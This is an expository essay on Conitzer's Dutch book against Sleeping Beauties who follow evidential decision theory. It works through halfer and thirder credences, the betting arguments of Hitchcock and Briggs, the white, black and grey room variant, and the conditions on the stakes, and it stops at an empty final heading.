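# Conitzer's Dutch book against Sleeping Beauties who follow evidential decision theory

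## Sleeping Beauty, two decision theories and the earlier betting arguments

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee an agent a loss, even though she finds each one acceptable when it is offered. Vincent Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, constructed one for a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about what to believe on waking with no memory of whether one has woken before. Evidential decision theory ranks each act by what the agent should expect given that she performs it. An agent who follows it accepts all of Conitzer's bets, whether she answers 1/2 or 1/3 to the original puzzle. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, had offered a proof that an evidential decision theorist who answers 1/2 is immune to Dutch books. The proof does not cover Conitzer's bets because it assumes that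 the agent has the same evidence at every awakening.

### The problem and its two answers

Adam Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000) gave the puzzle its standard form. On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her briefly on Monday, and again on Tuesday only if the coin landed Tails. A drug erases her memory of each awakening, and nothing in the room shows her what day it is. Beauty knows all this in advance. When she wakes, what credence (degree of belief, between 0 and 1) should she have that the coin landed Heads?

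Halfers answer 1/2 because the coin was fair and Beauty already knew she would wake at least once, so waking gives her no evidence about how the coin landed. Thirders answer 1/3 because, if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, only about a third of the awakenings would follow Heads, and Beauty has no reason to think her present awakening is special.

Elga sided with the thirders, using an argument that does not depend on long-run frequencies. He distinguished a possible world, which is a complete way the coin tosses and awakenings could go, from a centred world, which is a possible world together with a particular awakening in it. Beauty has two possible worlds to consider but three centred ones: Heads and Monday, Tails and Monday, and Tails and Tuesday. If she learned that the coin had landed Tails, she should divide her credence equally between Monday and Tuesday, because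 they would feel exactly alike to her. If she learned instead that today is Monday, her credence in Heads should be 1/2. The researchers need the result only to decide about Tuesday, so they could just as well toss the coin on Monday night, and she would then be judging a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. Heads-Monday therefore deserves the same credence as Tails-Monday, which deserves the same as Tails-Tuesday, so each gets 1/3.

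The 1/3 answer requires an odd change of mind. Beauty's credence in Heads goes from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on Monday, although she has learned nothing that rules out a possible world and has not yet taken the drug. Elga accepted this. On his account, Beauty has gone from treating her place in time as irrelevant to how the coin landed to treating it as relevant. On waking, her credence in Heads is 1/2 given that today is Monday and 0 given that it is Tuesday, and 1/3 is the weighted average of the two.

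David Lewis replied that her credence in Heads should stay at 1/2, with 1/4 for each of the Tails awakenings, so a Beauty who then learns it is Monday must raise her credence in Heads to 2/3. Many halfers find that jump hard to believe, and Briggs's Halfer Rule avoids it. Under this rule, Beauty uses her evidence only to rule out possible worlds where she would not have that evidence at any awakening, and she keeps the relative probabilities of the remaining worlds the same. Learning that it is Monday rules out neither Heads nor Tails, so her credence in Heads stays at 1/2. Philosophers also call this position double halfing. From here on, "halfer" means someone who follows this rule unless noted otherwise.

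Both answers generalise, and some notation helps. Let Cr(W) be the credence that possible world W deserves once Beauty has discarded the worlds her evidence excludes, and let N(W) be the number of awakenings in W that fit her present evidence. A halfer's credence in W is simply Cr(W). A thirder multiplies by the number of awakenings and rescales so that everything sums to 1:

thirder credence in W = Cr(W) × N(W) ÷ (the sum of Cr(V) × N(V) over all remaining worlds V)

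In the original problem, this gives Heads a weight of 1/2 × 1 and Tails a weight of 1/2 × 2, so their credences are 1/3 and 2/3.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

Which bets Beauty takes depends on both her credences and how she calculates a bet's value. If she follows evidential decision theory (EDT), she chooses the act with the highest expected value given that she performs it, taking into account what the act indicates about her other choices. If she follows causal decision theory (CDT), she chooses the act whose own effects have the highest expected value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the difference lies in the probabilities of the outcomes, which in CDT depend on the act only through what it brings about, not through what it is merely evidence for.

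Causal and evidential decision theory usually agree, but they disagree when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. For example, suppose two psychological twins are in separate rooms, and each can either keep 1 or have 10 sent to the other. Keeping the 1 leaves a twin better off by 1 whatever her sister does, so a causal theorist keeps it. An evidential theorist reasons that her sister will almost certainly make the same choice she does. She expects to get 10 if she sends and 1 if she keeps, so she sends.

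Beauty has the same beliefs, desires and way of deciding on Monday and Tuesday, and Briggs infers that she will bet the same way on both days. So an evidential Beauty considering a bet supposes that if she accepts it now and the coin landed Tails, she accepts it on both days. A causal Beauty may well agree, but she leaves the other bet out of the comparison because accepting now does not cause her to accept on the other day.

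### What makes a Dutch book fair

These Dutch books are all diachronic, meaning that a bookie offers the bets at different times. A sure loss from such bets is not always the agent's fault. Briggs gives the example of someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 1/2. A bookie sells her a ticket that costs 5 and pays 10 if she wins. The ticket is on rain if it is going to stay dry, and on dry weather if it is going to rain. She is certain to lose 5, but her credence is blameless, and she would have refused the ticket had she known how he chose it. A fair Dutch book must therefore work on an agent who knows the whole betting plan from the start, and no offer of a bet may tell her anything new.

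In Sleeping Beauty this condition is easy to break without noticing. Joseph Halpern proposed a pair of bets meant to guarantee thirders a loss. On Sunday Beauty takes a bet that wins 15 on Heads and loses 15 on Tails. On Monday she takes one that loses 20 on Heads and wins 10 on Tails, which looks fair to someone whose credence in Tails is 2/3. She loses 5 overall however the coin lands. Christopher Hitchcock saw that the argument fails once Tuesday is considered. If the bookie doesn't offer the second bet on Tuesday, a Beauty who knows his plan can infer from the offer that today is Monday. Her credence in Tails then drops to 1/2 and she turns the bet down. If he does offer it again on Tuesday, she wins 10 twice when the coin lands Tails and finishes 5 ahead.

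For the bets to be fair, the whole process by which they reach Beauty must not draw on information that she lacks. Conitzer, following Hitchcock, notes that the bookie's own ignorance is not enough, since a bookie who has lost track of the days would still be unfair if a helper kept him out of the room on Tuesdays. Hitchcock's safeguard was to have the bookie go through the experiment beside her, sleeping, waking and forgetting on her schedule. He then cannot treat Monday and Tuesday differently, so he must offer the same bet at every awakening.

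### Hitchcock's bets and the evidential escape

In 2004 Hitchcock used this arrangement against halfers. The bookie sells Beauty two kinds of bet at even odds: a bet of 15 on Tails on Sunday, and a bet of 10 on Heads at each awakening.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | −15 | +15 |
| Monday | +10 | −10 |
| Tuesday | asleep | −10 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

Everyone would consider the Sunday bet fair. The awakening bet looks fair to a halfer who follows CDT, because 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 10 = 0, and the bookie can add a small sweetener e to each payoff so that she prefers to accept it. Even if she foresees that she will also accept on the other day, the expected loss from that bet is the same whether she accepts or declines now, so it cancels and accepting is still better by e. A thirder who follows CDT values the same bet, without the sweetener, at 1/3 × 10 − 2/3 × 10 = −10/3 and declines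 it. So Hitchcock seemed to have a betting argument for 1/3.

Frank Arntzenius had already noticed, in 2002, what goes wrong if Beauty follows EDT, and Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Sleeping Beauty*, raised doubts about Hitchcock's argument of their own. Conitzer credits them with the point that the evidential halfer escapes. To her, accepting now means losing 10 once if Tails is a single bet, but she knows that under Tails there are two, and she expects to accept both. Her sum is

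1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 20 = −5

and she declines. She is left holding only the Sunday bet, which wins 15 or loses 15 with equal chances, and there is no sure loss. Her credence in Heads is still 1/2 although she refuses an even-money bet on Heads. There is nothing incoherent in this, since her decision commits 10 if the coin landed Heads and 20 if it landed Tails.

Draper and Pust later constructed a different Dutch book in favour of 1/3, meant to avoid such worries. As Conitzer describes it, the bookie tells Beauty that it is Monday before he offers the later bet. A halfer of Lewis's kind then has a credence of 2/3 in Heads. Suppose she took Hitchcock's Sunday bet, and the bookie now offers her a bet that wins 10 on Heads and loses 20 on Tails. At a credence of 2/3 this bet is fair, but if she takes it she loses 5 overall however the coin lands. Following EDT does not prevent this loss, because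 the Monday bet is offered only once in each world, so her choice is not evidence about any other such bet. A follower of the Halfer Rule still has a credence of 1/2, values the bet at −5 and refuses it. The Monday bet is therefore a good argument against Lewis's version of halfing but not against the Halfer Rule.

### Bets against evidential thirders, and a proof of safety

Although EDT protects the halfer from the earlier pair of bets, Briggs showed that a thirder who follows EDT can be Dutch-booked with another pair that satisfies the fairness condition.

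| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | 15 + 2e | −15 + e |
| Monday | −20 + e | 5 + e |
| Tuesday | asleep | 5 + e |
| Total | −5 + 3e | −5 + 3e |

On Sunday the first bet is worth 3e/2 to Beauty, so she takes it. When she wakes, a thirder who follows EDT gives Tails a credence of 2/3 and also supposes that under Tails she collects twice:

1/3 × (−20 + e) + 2/3 × (10 + 2e) = 5e/3

The thesis prints 3e here, an arithmetic error that doesn't change the sign. The value is positive, so she accepts at each awakening, and if e is small, she is guaranteed to lose nearly 5.

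Her trouble is double counting. The second Tails awakening has already raised her credence in Tails, and then it raises her winnings under Tails as well. The causal halfer has the opposite trouble, since the second awakening affects neither her credence nor her estimate of what is at stake. Briggs's positive result is that counting it exactly once is safe. Let X(W) be what a single acceptance of the bet pays in world W, with losses negative. An agent is immune to Dutch books if she accepts a bet exactly when

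the sum over worlds of Cr(W) × N(W) × X(W) is greater than 0

Briggs calls this betting at thirder odds, but a bettor need not be a thirder to do it. A thirder who follows CDT has the factor N(W) in her credences. Her expected value for the bet is the sum above divided by a positive number (the one that makes her credences add up to 1), so it has the same sign as the sum. A halfer who follows EDT has credences without the factor, but she regards herself as accepting the bet N(W) times in W, so she counts her payoff there as N(W) × X(W) and gets the same sum.

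The argument rests on several assumptions. Beauty must be certain that, within any one world, she bets the same way at all the awakenings she cannot tell apart. Taking a bet must give her no evidence about what she is betting on and must cause her no gain or loss besides the payoff. Her credences over possible worlds must obey the probability calculus, and she must update them by conditionalisation. Conitzer points out that Briggs also implicitly assumes that every awakening brings Beauty the same information.

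In the original problem, betting this way keeps her safe from a sure loss. She takes the Sunday bet only if its expected value, judged on Sunday, is positive. The sum in the rule is the expected total of the awakening bets, also judged on Sunday, and she accepts those bets only if it is positive. All the bets together therefore have a positive expected value, so they cannot lose money in every world.

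Briggs's own proof is less direct but covers a wider range of bets. It introduces an imaginary agent who shares Beauty's credences over possible worlds but bets only once in each. Teller had proved in 1973 that such an agent is immune to Dutch books if she conditionalises. For any bet that Beauty accepts, Briggs groups together the worlds in which it pays the same amount, then constructs a matching bet for the imaginary agent by multiplying the payoff in each group by the expected number of awakenings there. The agent will accept this bet because her expected value for it equals the sum in Beauty's rule. Since an average lies between the smallest and largest values, every group in which the bet wins contains a world where Beauty wins at least as much as the agent, and every group in which it loses contains a world where Beauty loses no more than the agent. Briggs concludes that a Dutch book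 against Beauty could be turned into one against the imaginary agent, which Teller's theorem rules out.

An argument from accuracy supports the same pairings without involving money. The Brier score measures the inaccuracy of a credence by squaring its distance from the truth, where truth counts as 1 and falsehood as 0. If Beauty's credence in Heads on waking is p, she is inaccurate once under Heads, by (1 − p)², and twice under Tails, by p² each time. The expected total is lowest when p is 1/3, and the expected average per awakening is lowest when p is 1/2. Briggs argues that a causal theorist should use the total, since being wrong on Monday does not cause Beauty to be wrong on Tuesday, and that an evidential theorist should use the average, since she treats one error as conclusive evidence of the other. This is less compelling than the betting argument, because it depends on which measure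 of inaccuracy suits which theory, and choosing the wrong measure does not guarantee a loss.

Given these betting results, a Dutch book argument can settle the choice between 1/2 and 1/3 only if it assumes a decision theory. One can still argue from a decision theory to a credence. In *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, Zhang (2026) defends halfing partly on the ground that EDT suits the problem better than CDT. However, Zhang defends Lewis's version of halfing, which the Monday bet described above defeats under either theory.

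The table gives the value of one awakening bet to each of the four possible Beauties in the original problem. It leaves out the sweeteners, which are enough to make a Beauty accept a bet with a value of 0.

| Beauty | Hitchcock's bet (+10 Heads, −10 Tails) | Briggs's bet (−20 Heads, +5 Tails) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfer, CDT | 0 | −7.5 | Hitchcock's bets catch her |
| Thirder, CDT | −10/3 | −10/3 | Immune |
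| Halfer, EDT | −5 | −5 | Immune |
| Thirder, EDT | −10 | 0 | Briggs's bets catch her |

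## The white, black and grey rooms: how Conitzer's bets work

Briggs's proof covers a Beauty whose awakenings all look the same to her. Conitzer built a case in which they look different, although the difference gives her no reason to bet one way rather than another.

Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday and always wakes twice, once on Monday and once on Tuesday. On Tuesday she doesn't remember waking on Monday. Each time, she wakes in a white, black or grey room, and the colour is all she learns. Two fair coins determine the colours. The Monday coin has a white side and a black side, and Monday's room is the colour it lands on. The Tuesday coin has a grey side and a side marked "opposite". If it lands Grey, Tuesday's room is grey. If it lands Opposite, Tuesday's room is black when Monday's was white, and white when Monday's was black. The four possible worlds, labelled by their two coin results,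 each have probability 1/4.

| | WG | WO | BO | BG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | white | white | black | black |
| Tuesday | grey | black | white | grey |

Suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. BG has no white room, so she rules it out. A halfer keeps the other three worlds in their old proportions and gives each 1/3. A thirder multiplies each world's probability by its number of white awakenings, which is one in every case, and also gets 1/3. Lewis's kind of halfer starts with 1/4 in each world, divides it equally between the two awakenings there, and then discards the awakenings that aren't white. Three awakenings remain with equal credence, so each again gets 1/3. All three therefore agree that the Tuesday coin landed Opposite with probability 2/3. A black room gives the same figures, except that WG is ruled out instead of BG.

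Both Opposite worlds contain a white room, but only one of the two Grey worlds does, so a white room is ordinary evidence for Opposite. The rise from 1/2 to 2/3 therefore doesn't depend on any thirder principle. Monday's room is never grey, so Beauty knows on Sunday that her credence in Opposite will be 2/3 the next day. Halfers criticize thirders for a foreseeable shift of this kind in the original problem, but here the halfers' own rule requires one.

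### The two bets

On Sunday the bookie offers Beauty bet 1, which costs 20 and pays 42 if the Tuesday coin lands Grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her bet 2, which costs 24 and pays 33 if the Tuesday coin lands Opposite. He offers nothing in a grey room, where she could see that bet 2 had lost.

The bookie only needs to know the colour of the room. If he sleeps, wakes and forgets on Beauty's schedule, as in Hitchcock's arrangement, he sees the colour when she does, so she learns nothing from his offer that she couldn't learn by looking around. The plan still works if he explains all of it to her on Sunday.

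The table shows what she gains or loses, after subtracting the price of each bet, if she accepts everything.

| | WG | WO | BO | BG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday (bet 1) | +22 | −20 | −20 | +22 |
| Monday (bet 2) | −24 | +9 | +9 | −24 |
| Tuesday (bet 2) | no bet | +9 | +9 | no bet |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Causal and evidential theorists both take bet 1, since on Sunday it is worth

1/2 × 22 − 1/2 × 20 = +1

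They part company over bet 2. Suppose again that the room is white. A Beauty who follows CDT counts only what this bet will bring her:

2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2

She declines, and she would decline in a black room for the same reason. She ends up with bet 1 alone, on which she either wins 22 or loses 20, so she faces no sure loss.

A Beauty who follows EDT asks what her choice indicates about the other room. The bet has the same price and the same prize in both, and the two rooms play mirror-image parts in the experiment, so she can find no reason why she would accept in one and refuse in the other. Given this link, which an evidential theorist might contest, accepting in the white room means that she also accepts in the black room if she wakes in one. If the Tuesday coin landed Opposite, she does wake in one, and she wins 9 twice. If it landed Grey, today is Monday, tomorrow's room is grey,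 and she loses 24 once. Accepting is therefore worth

2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = +4

Declining is worth 0, because it indicates that she declines in the black room too. So she accepts, and she accepts in the black room by the same reasoning. She has then taken every bet and is certain to lose 2. The calculation is the same whether she is a halfer or a thirder.

### The missing black room

Bet 1 is a good bet, so the trouble must lie with bet 2. Judged from Sunday, a policy of accepting bet 2 whenever the bookie offers it is worth

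1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3

Together with the +1 from bet 1, this accounts for the loss of 2. The amounts at stake, 18 and 24, are the same as in Beauty's calculation in the white room. Only the weights change, from 1/2 and 1/2 to 2/3 and 1/3, which is enough to make her follow a policy on Monday that she would reject on Sunday.

Conitzer explains the change as a selection bias. Sorting the winnings from bet 2 by room colour instead of by day makes the bias easiest to see.

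| | WG | WO | BO | BG | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting in white rooms | −24 | +9 | +9 | 0 | −6 |
| Accepting in black rooms | 0 | +9 | +9 | −24 | −6 |

Over all four worlds, accepting is equally bad in either colour of room. When Beauty sees white, she deletes the BG column. The white row still adds up to −6, but the black row now adds up to +18, because BG was the only world where accepting in a black room lost her money. With a credence of 1/3 in each remaining world, the white row contributes −2 and the black row +6, for a total of +4, so she accepts.

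She is right that BG didn't happen. Her mistake, on this account, is to count her winnings in black rooms in favour of her present choice after her evidence has ruled out the one case where she loses there. A causal theorist in a white room ignores the black row, so the bias can't affect her.

In a black room, Beauty rules out WG instead. Across the two rooms, she counts the loss in each Grey world once but the double win in each Opposite world twice. This is the same double counting that made Briggs's evidential thirder exploitable in the original problem. The evidential halfer was safe there because waking left her credence in Tails at 1/2. Here the colour of the room rightly raises her credence in Opposite, and she then doubles the winnings too.

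### Why there is a grey room

Brian Kierland and Bradley Monton pointed out in 2005 that Beauty's awakenings need not look alike, and they suggested telling them apart by the colour of her pyjamas. Titelbaum (2008) used a similar device, coloured paper, to argue for the answer 1/3. In his variant, Technicolor Beauty, everything is as in the original problem except that a friend of Beauty's also rolls a die. If the number is odd, he leaves a red piece of paper in her room on Monday and a blue one on Tuesday. If it is even, the colours are the other way round. When Beauty wakes and sees red, she can refer to today as "the red-paper day", so she has learned a fact about the world that doesn't depend on her place in it: she is awake on the red-paper day. Under Tails this was bound to happen, but under Heads it happens only if the number was odd. Her credence in Heads should therefore be

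(1/2 × 1/2) ÷ (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3

The die has nothing to do with the coin, so Titelbaum concludes that 1/3 is also the answer to the original problem. He argues that seeing the colored paper doesn't change the answer. After Beauty wakes but before she notices the paper, she knows that she is about to see either red or blue and that her credence in Heads should be 1/3 in either case, so it should be 1/3 already.

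Under the Halfer Rule, Beauty's credence in Heads is 1/2 just before she sees the paper and 1/3 once she has seen it. Titelbaum considers this a serious objection to the rule. Her credence also falls below 1/2 if she notices any other detail that she isn't sure of meeting at both awakenings, such as a fly or an experimenter's cough. Briggs made a similar complaint, but only after finishing the discussion of Dutch books. Conitzer saw that cases of this kind also matter to the betting argument.

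Technicolor Beauty has almost the same structure as the coloured rooms. Red and blue paper correspond to white and black rooms, and sleeping through Tuesday corresponds to waking in a grey room. The same bets, with Heads in place of Grey and Tails in place of Opposite, form a Dutch book against an evidential Beauty who follows the Halfer Rule. But the bets depend on a credence of 1/3 in Heads, which some halfers reject. John Pittard argued that a halfer should keep her credence in Heads at 1/2 after seeing the paper. Zhang also rejects the Technicolor argument, arguing that it treats overlapping events as disjoint.

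Conitzer describes one way of reaching the figure Pittard wants. Beauty treats her present awakening as a random draw from all the awakenings in the actual world. If the coin landed Heads and Monday's paper is red, there is only one awakening, so the draw is certain to show her red. If the coin landed Tails, there is one red awakening and one blue, so the chance of red is 1/2. The single Heads world that fits her evidence then has a weight of 1/4 × 1, and the two Tails worlds have a weight of 1/4 × 1/2 each. Her credence in Heads comes out at 1/2, as it also would for Lewis's kind of halfer. If she follows EDT, she values bet 2 at

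1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3

which is exactly its value on Sunday, and she refuses it. So in Technicolor Beauty, a halfer of this kind could follow EDT and avoid the loss.

The grey room prevents Beauty from avoiding the Dutch book that way. Since she wakes twice in every world, a random draw shows her a white room with probability 1/2 in each of WG, WO and BO. The three worlds therefore keep equal weights, so her credence in Grey is 1/3 and she accepts bet 2, like everyone else who follows EDT.

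Waking Beauty twice in every world isn't enough to make the rules agree. In *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, Conitzer (2015) describes another experiment with two awakenings and two fair coins. Beauty sees the result of one coin on Monday and the other on Tuesday, but she can't tell which coin she is looking at. If she sees Heads, the Halfer Rule leaves her with three equally likely worlds, and the coins match in only one of them. Her credence that they match falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the same happens if she sees Tails. A thirder stays at 1/2 because she counts the world with two Heads twice, and the random-draw rule also gives 1/2. The rules disagree because in some worlds Beauty sees the same thing on both days. In the coloured rooms, the word "opposite" on the Tuesday coin prevents this.

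Conitzer thinks that example refutes the Halfer Rule, but he also sees a problem with the random-draw rule. In a case of Pittard's, the rule assigns different credences to two people who have the same information, and a bookie could profit by betting with both. The Dutch book against EDT doesn't depend on which rule is right, because the two agree about the coloured rooms.

A halfer could resist by borrowing Nick Bostrom's idea of sorting awakenings into reference classes. She might say that white and black awakenings belong to one class and grey awakenings to another, and that the random draw is only from the class she is in. WG would then contain one relevant awakening instead of two, her credence in Grey would return to 1/2, and she would refuse bet 2. Conitzer replies that it is hard to justify this classification without mentioning the bets, and that credences shouldn't depend on which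 bets a bookie offers. This seems right, because the grey awakening is as much a part of the experiment as the others, and the only special thing about it is that no bet comes with it. Because the credences are so hard to dispute, Conitzer blames this loss on EDT and not on halfing.

### The gap in Briggs's proof

Briggs showed that Beauty is safe from Dutch books if she accepts a bet exactly when the sum of Cr(W) × N(W) × X(W) is positive, and that an evidential halfer bets this way. When every awakening brings the same information, N(W) can be the number of awakenings in W. In the coloured rooms, it has to be the number of awakenings in W that fit what Beauty sees now. WG, for example, contains one white awakening and one grey, so the number is 1 if she sees white or grey and 0 if she sees black. N(W, I) is the number of awakenings in W at which she has information I.

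Now let c(W) be whatever Beauty expects to win in W from bets she accepts on information other than I. Conitzer asks what would follow if her present choice told her nothing about those other bets. An evidential theorist would then compare

accepting: N(W, I) × X(W) + c(W)

declining: c(W)

c(W) is the same on both lines, so it cancels, and an evidential halfer accepts exactly when the sum of Cr(W) × N(W, I) × X(W) is positive. In the white room, that sum is 1/3 × (−24 + 9 + 9) = −2, so she would decline bet 2 and avoid the Dutch book.

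But her choice in the white room is evidence about what she does in the black room. In WO and BO, c(W) is 9 if she accepts and 0 if she declines, so it no longer cancels. It adds 1/3 × (9 + 9) = 6 to the value of accepting, bringing that value to +4.

Briggs's argument therefore fails at the claim that an evidential halfer follows the safe rule. The rule still works if Beauty applies it separately to each colour, as a causal thirder does. The sum for each colour has the same sign as the total she would expect, on Sunday, from the bets she would take on seeing that colour, so the argument that she was safe in the original problem still applies.

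Conitzer also explains the failure in terms of two mistakes that usually cancel out. They are mistakes from a causal thirder's point of view, and a halfer wouldn't agree that she makes one. The halfer's mistake is to give a world no extra credence for containing several awakenings she can't tell apart. The evidential theorist's mistake is to count the payoff of her act once for each awakening in a world that is alike for the purposes of her decision. In the original problem, the two Tails awakenings are both alike in this sense and impossible to tell apart, so the mistakes cancel. The white and black rooms are also alike for her decision, but Beauty can tell them apart. Once she sees a white room, each world that is still possible contains only one white awakening, so the halfer's mistake doesn't arise, but EDT still counts the payoff twice under Opposite.

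### Choosing other stakes

There is nothing special about the figures 20, 42, 24 and 33. Suppose that bet 1 wins a on Grey and loses b on Opposite, and that bet 2 wins g on Opposite and loses l on Grey, all after subtracting the price. If Beauty is certain that she will choose the same way in both coloured rooms, the Dutch book needs four things:

- She takes bet 1 on Sunday: 1/2 × a − 1/2 × b > 0, so a > b.
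- She takes bet 2 on waking: 2/3 × 2g − 1/3 × l > 0, so 4g > l.
- She loses overall on Grey: a − l < 0, so l > a.
- She loses overall on Opposite: 2g − b < 0, so b > 2g.

These combine into a single chain:

4g > l > a > b > 2g

With the original figures, the inequality is 36 > 24 > 22 > 20 > 18. Since 4g is greater than 2g for any positive prize g, the bookie can choose any such prize and fit the other three amounts between 2g and 4g.

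The chain also guarantees that a causal theorist refuses bet 2. She values it at (2g − l)/3, which is negative whenever l exceeds 2g. On Sunday, the value of always accepting it is (2g − l)/2, which has the same sign, so her choice on waking matches what she would have wanted on Sunday. The evidential theorist's choice on waking differs from what she would have wanted on Sunday whenever l lies between 2g and 4g.

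Briggs's bets against the evidential thirder satisfy the same chain of inequalities, with Heads in place of Grey and Tails in place of Opposite. Without the small sweeteners added to each payoff, the figures are 20, 20, 15, 15 and 10, and the sweeteners turn the two equalities into strict inequalities. The two Dutch books thus rely on the same range of stakes, but an evidential halfer is vulnerable to Conitzer's because the coloured rooms give her the credences that only a thirder had in the original problem.

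The chain keeps the bookie's guaranteed win below g. Beauty loses l − a on Grey and b − 2g on Opposite. Because a is greater than b and l is less than 4g, these two losses add up to less than 2g, so the smaller is less than g. Conitzer's stakes, with g = 9, make Beauty lose only 2 in every world. If the bookie keeps g at 9 but sets l = 35, a = 27 and b = 26, Beauty still accepts every bet and loses 8 in every world.

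## Does the sure loss show that evidential decision theory is irrational?

Beauty accepts bet 2 because she treats her choice in a white room as evidence about her choice in a black one. An evidential theorist could deny that it is evidence. Beauty would still treat her choice as evidence about what she does in awakenings she can't tell apart from the present one, since this protects a halfer from Hitchcock's bets. But she would not treat it as evidence about what she does in awakenings that look different. Bet 2 would then be worth −2 to her in either colour of room, and she would refuse it.

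### Whether one room is evidence about the other

Conitzer admits that some details would make this denial reasonable. Suppose a neurologist examined Beauty before the experiment and found that she makes decisions in white rooms with one part of her brain and in black rooms with an entirely separate part. Beauty could then sensibly treat the two choices as unrelated. She could not do so if the neurologist had instead found that colour has no influence on the part of her brain that makes decisions. The bets only have to succeed in one version of the case, because a theory of rational choice should give good advice in that version too.

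He also thinks that Beauty should assume a link when she has no neurological report. If we see Kim being kind to someone who happens to be on her left, we expect her to be kind to other people on her left. It would be absurd not to expect the same for people on her right, unless we knew, for example, that she hears badly in her right ear and finds this frustrating. Beauty knows of no such difference between white and black.

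Nor does the link have to be perfect. Conitzer notes that the bets still work if Beauty is only 99% confident that she would choose the same way in the other room, and in fact they work with much less. Let d be the amount by which accepting here, rather than declining, raises the probability that she accepts in the other coloured room if she wakes there. As before, bet 2 wins g on Opposite and loses l on Grey. Accepting is then better than declining by

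2/3 × g(1 + d) − 1/3 × l

so she accepts when 2g(1 + d) > l. With Conitzer's stakes, this means 18(1 + d) > 24, or d > 1/3. If she is 99% confident of a match whichever way she chooses, d is 0.98.

A bookie who faces a weaker link can change the stakes. Bet 1 wins a on Grey and loses b on Opposite, and he needs

2g(1 + d) > l > a > b > 2g

which leaves him room for any d above 0. If d is only 0.1, he can set g = 100, l = 216, a = 210 and b = 206. Beauty takes every bet and loses 6 in every world. A weak link limits his guaranteed win to less than g × d, but he can make up for that by raising g.

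To be safe from all such bets, Beauty therefore needs d to be zero or less. She might meet this condition by being certain, before she decides, how she chooses in black rooms, since her present choice would then give her no evidence about them. But she would then also be certain how she chooses in awakenings that look exactly like this one. A halfer would lose her protection against Hitchcock's bets, and a thirder would be safe only because EDT would then recommend the same choices as CDT.

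### What the bookie knows

The bookie bases his bets only on the colour of the room, which Beauty can also see, so she can't blame her loss on his knowing more than she does either. For Conitzer, the strongest sign of irrationality is that she still accepts the bets when she knows the bookie's whole plan and can work out on Sunday that she will lose 2.

Foreseeing the loss doesn't help her much. If she expects to accept bet 2 later and can't prevent it, she should still take bet 1. Refusing it would avoid a sure loss, but she would then either win 18 or lose 24, for an expected loss of 3, which is worse than losing 2 for certain. The bookie needs bet 1 to make the loss certain, but she loses money because she is willing to accept bet 2.

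### Two Beauties with ordinary memories

Conitzer gives a version of the case in which nobody forgets anything, to answer the objection that EDT goes wrong only for people who lose their memories between bets. Two Beauties, White and Black, sleep in separate rooms and can't communicate. On Monday the researchers wake White if the original Beauty would have woken in a white room on either day, and Black if the original would have woken in a black one. WO and BO become a single world, WB, in which both women wake. In world W only White wakes, and in world B only Black does.

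The two are psychological twins who bet from a joint account, and each wants only to maximise its balance. Conitzer splits bet 1 in half so that each twin can buy one half on Sunday.

| | W (1/4) | WB (1/2) | B (1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White's half of bet 1 | +11 | −10 | +11 |
| Black's half of bet 1 | +11 | −10 | +11 |
| White's bet 2 | −24 | +9 | asleep |
| Black's bet 2 | asleep | +9 | −24 |
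| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 |

When White wakes, she rules out B and gives WB a credence of 2/3. Halfers and thirders agree on this credence, since she knows which Beauty she is and wakes at most once. If she follows EDT, she supposes that Black will choose as she does, so she values bet 2 at +4 and accepts. Black does the same. A single bookie would know more than either woman, so Conitzer uses two bookies, who each deal with one Beauty and share an account.

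The Dutch book doesn't require sleep or amnesia either. A commenter on Paul Christiano's *EDT with updating double counts*, an essay on a related betting problem, replaced Conitzer's two Beauties with two people who each try to prove a different mathematical statement. Proving your own statement corresponds to waking in your own room, and the bets are on whether both statements are true. The probabilities differ slightly, so the bookie has to adjust his stakes, but the Dutch book works the same way. The bets do need at least two choices that are evidence about each other and are made with different information.

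Without amnesia, however, the loser is a pair of people, and Conitzer is cautious about calling a pair irrational. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two prisoners who each choose rationally can end up with an outcome they both like less than another they could have reached. But he points out that the prisoners have different preferences, whereas White and Black want the same thing.

Wolfgang Schwarz (2008), in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, had already argued that linked players can be certain to lose without being irrational. In his example, you and a clone each have a box, and a single coin toss determines whether both boxes contain 60 or both are empty. If you open yours, you gain 60 if it is full and pay 40 if it is empty. You pay another 40 if your clone opens an empty box. Schwarz adds a side bet that costs 65 and pays 140 if the boxes are empty. If you both take the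 side bet and open your boxes, you each lose 5 however the coin landed.

Schwarz thinks you should open the box anyway. Given that your clone opens hers, you lose 5 by opening yours and can expect to lose 15 by leaving it shut. You would prefer that neither of you open, but you control only your own box. He says the same of a halfer Beauty who follows CDT and loses to bets like Hitchcock's. She controls only what she does now, and given what she does on the other day, accepting is her better option. The same money is at stake for her at both awakenings, so her preferences are the same at each. If Schwarz is right, then, a joint loss doesn't prove irrationality even when the preferences are the same.

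An evidential theorist can't simply use this excuse, and Schwarz, who rejects EDT, doesn't offer it on her behalf. His players lose because opening the box is better for each of them whatever the other does. For White, by contrast, accepting bet 2 lowers the expected balance of the account by 2 if she holds Black's choice fixed, whether Black accepts or refuses. Judged from Sunday, the pair also does better if both refuse. Accepting comes out better only in the calculation White makes after waking, when she has ruled out B and expects Black to accept if she does. To defend accepting, she has to argue that this is the right calculation to make at that point.

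### Sunday's plan and Monday's choice

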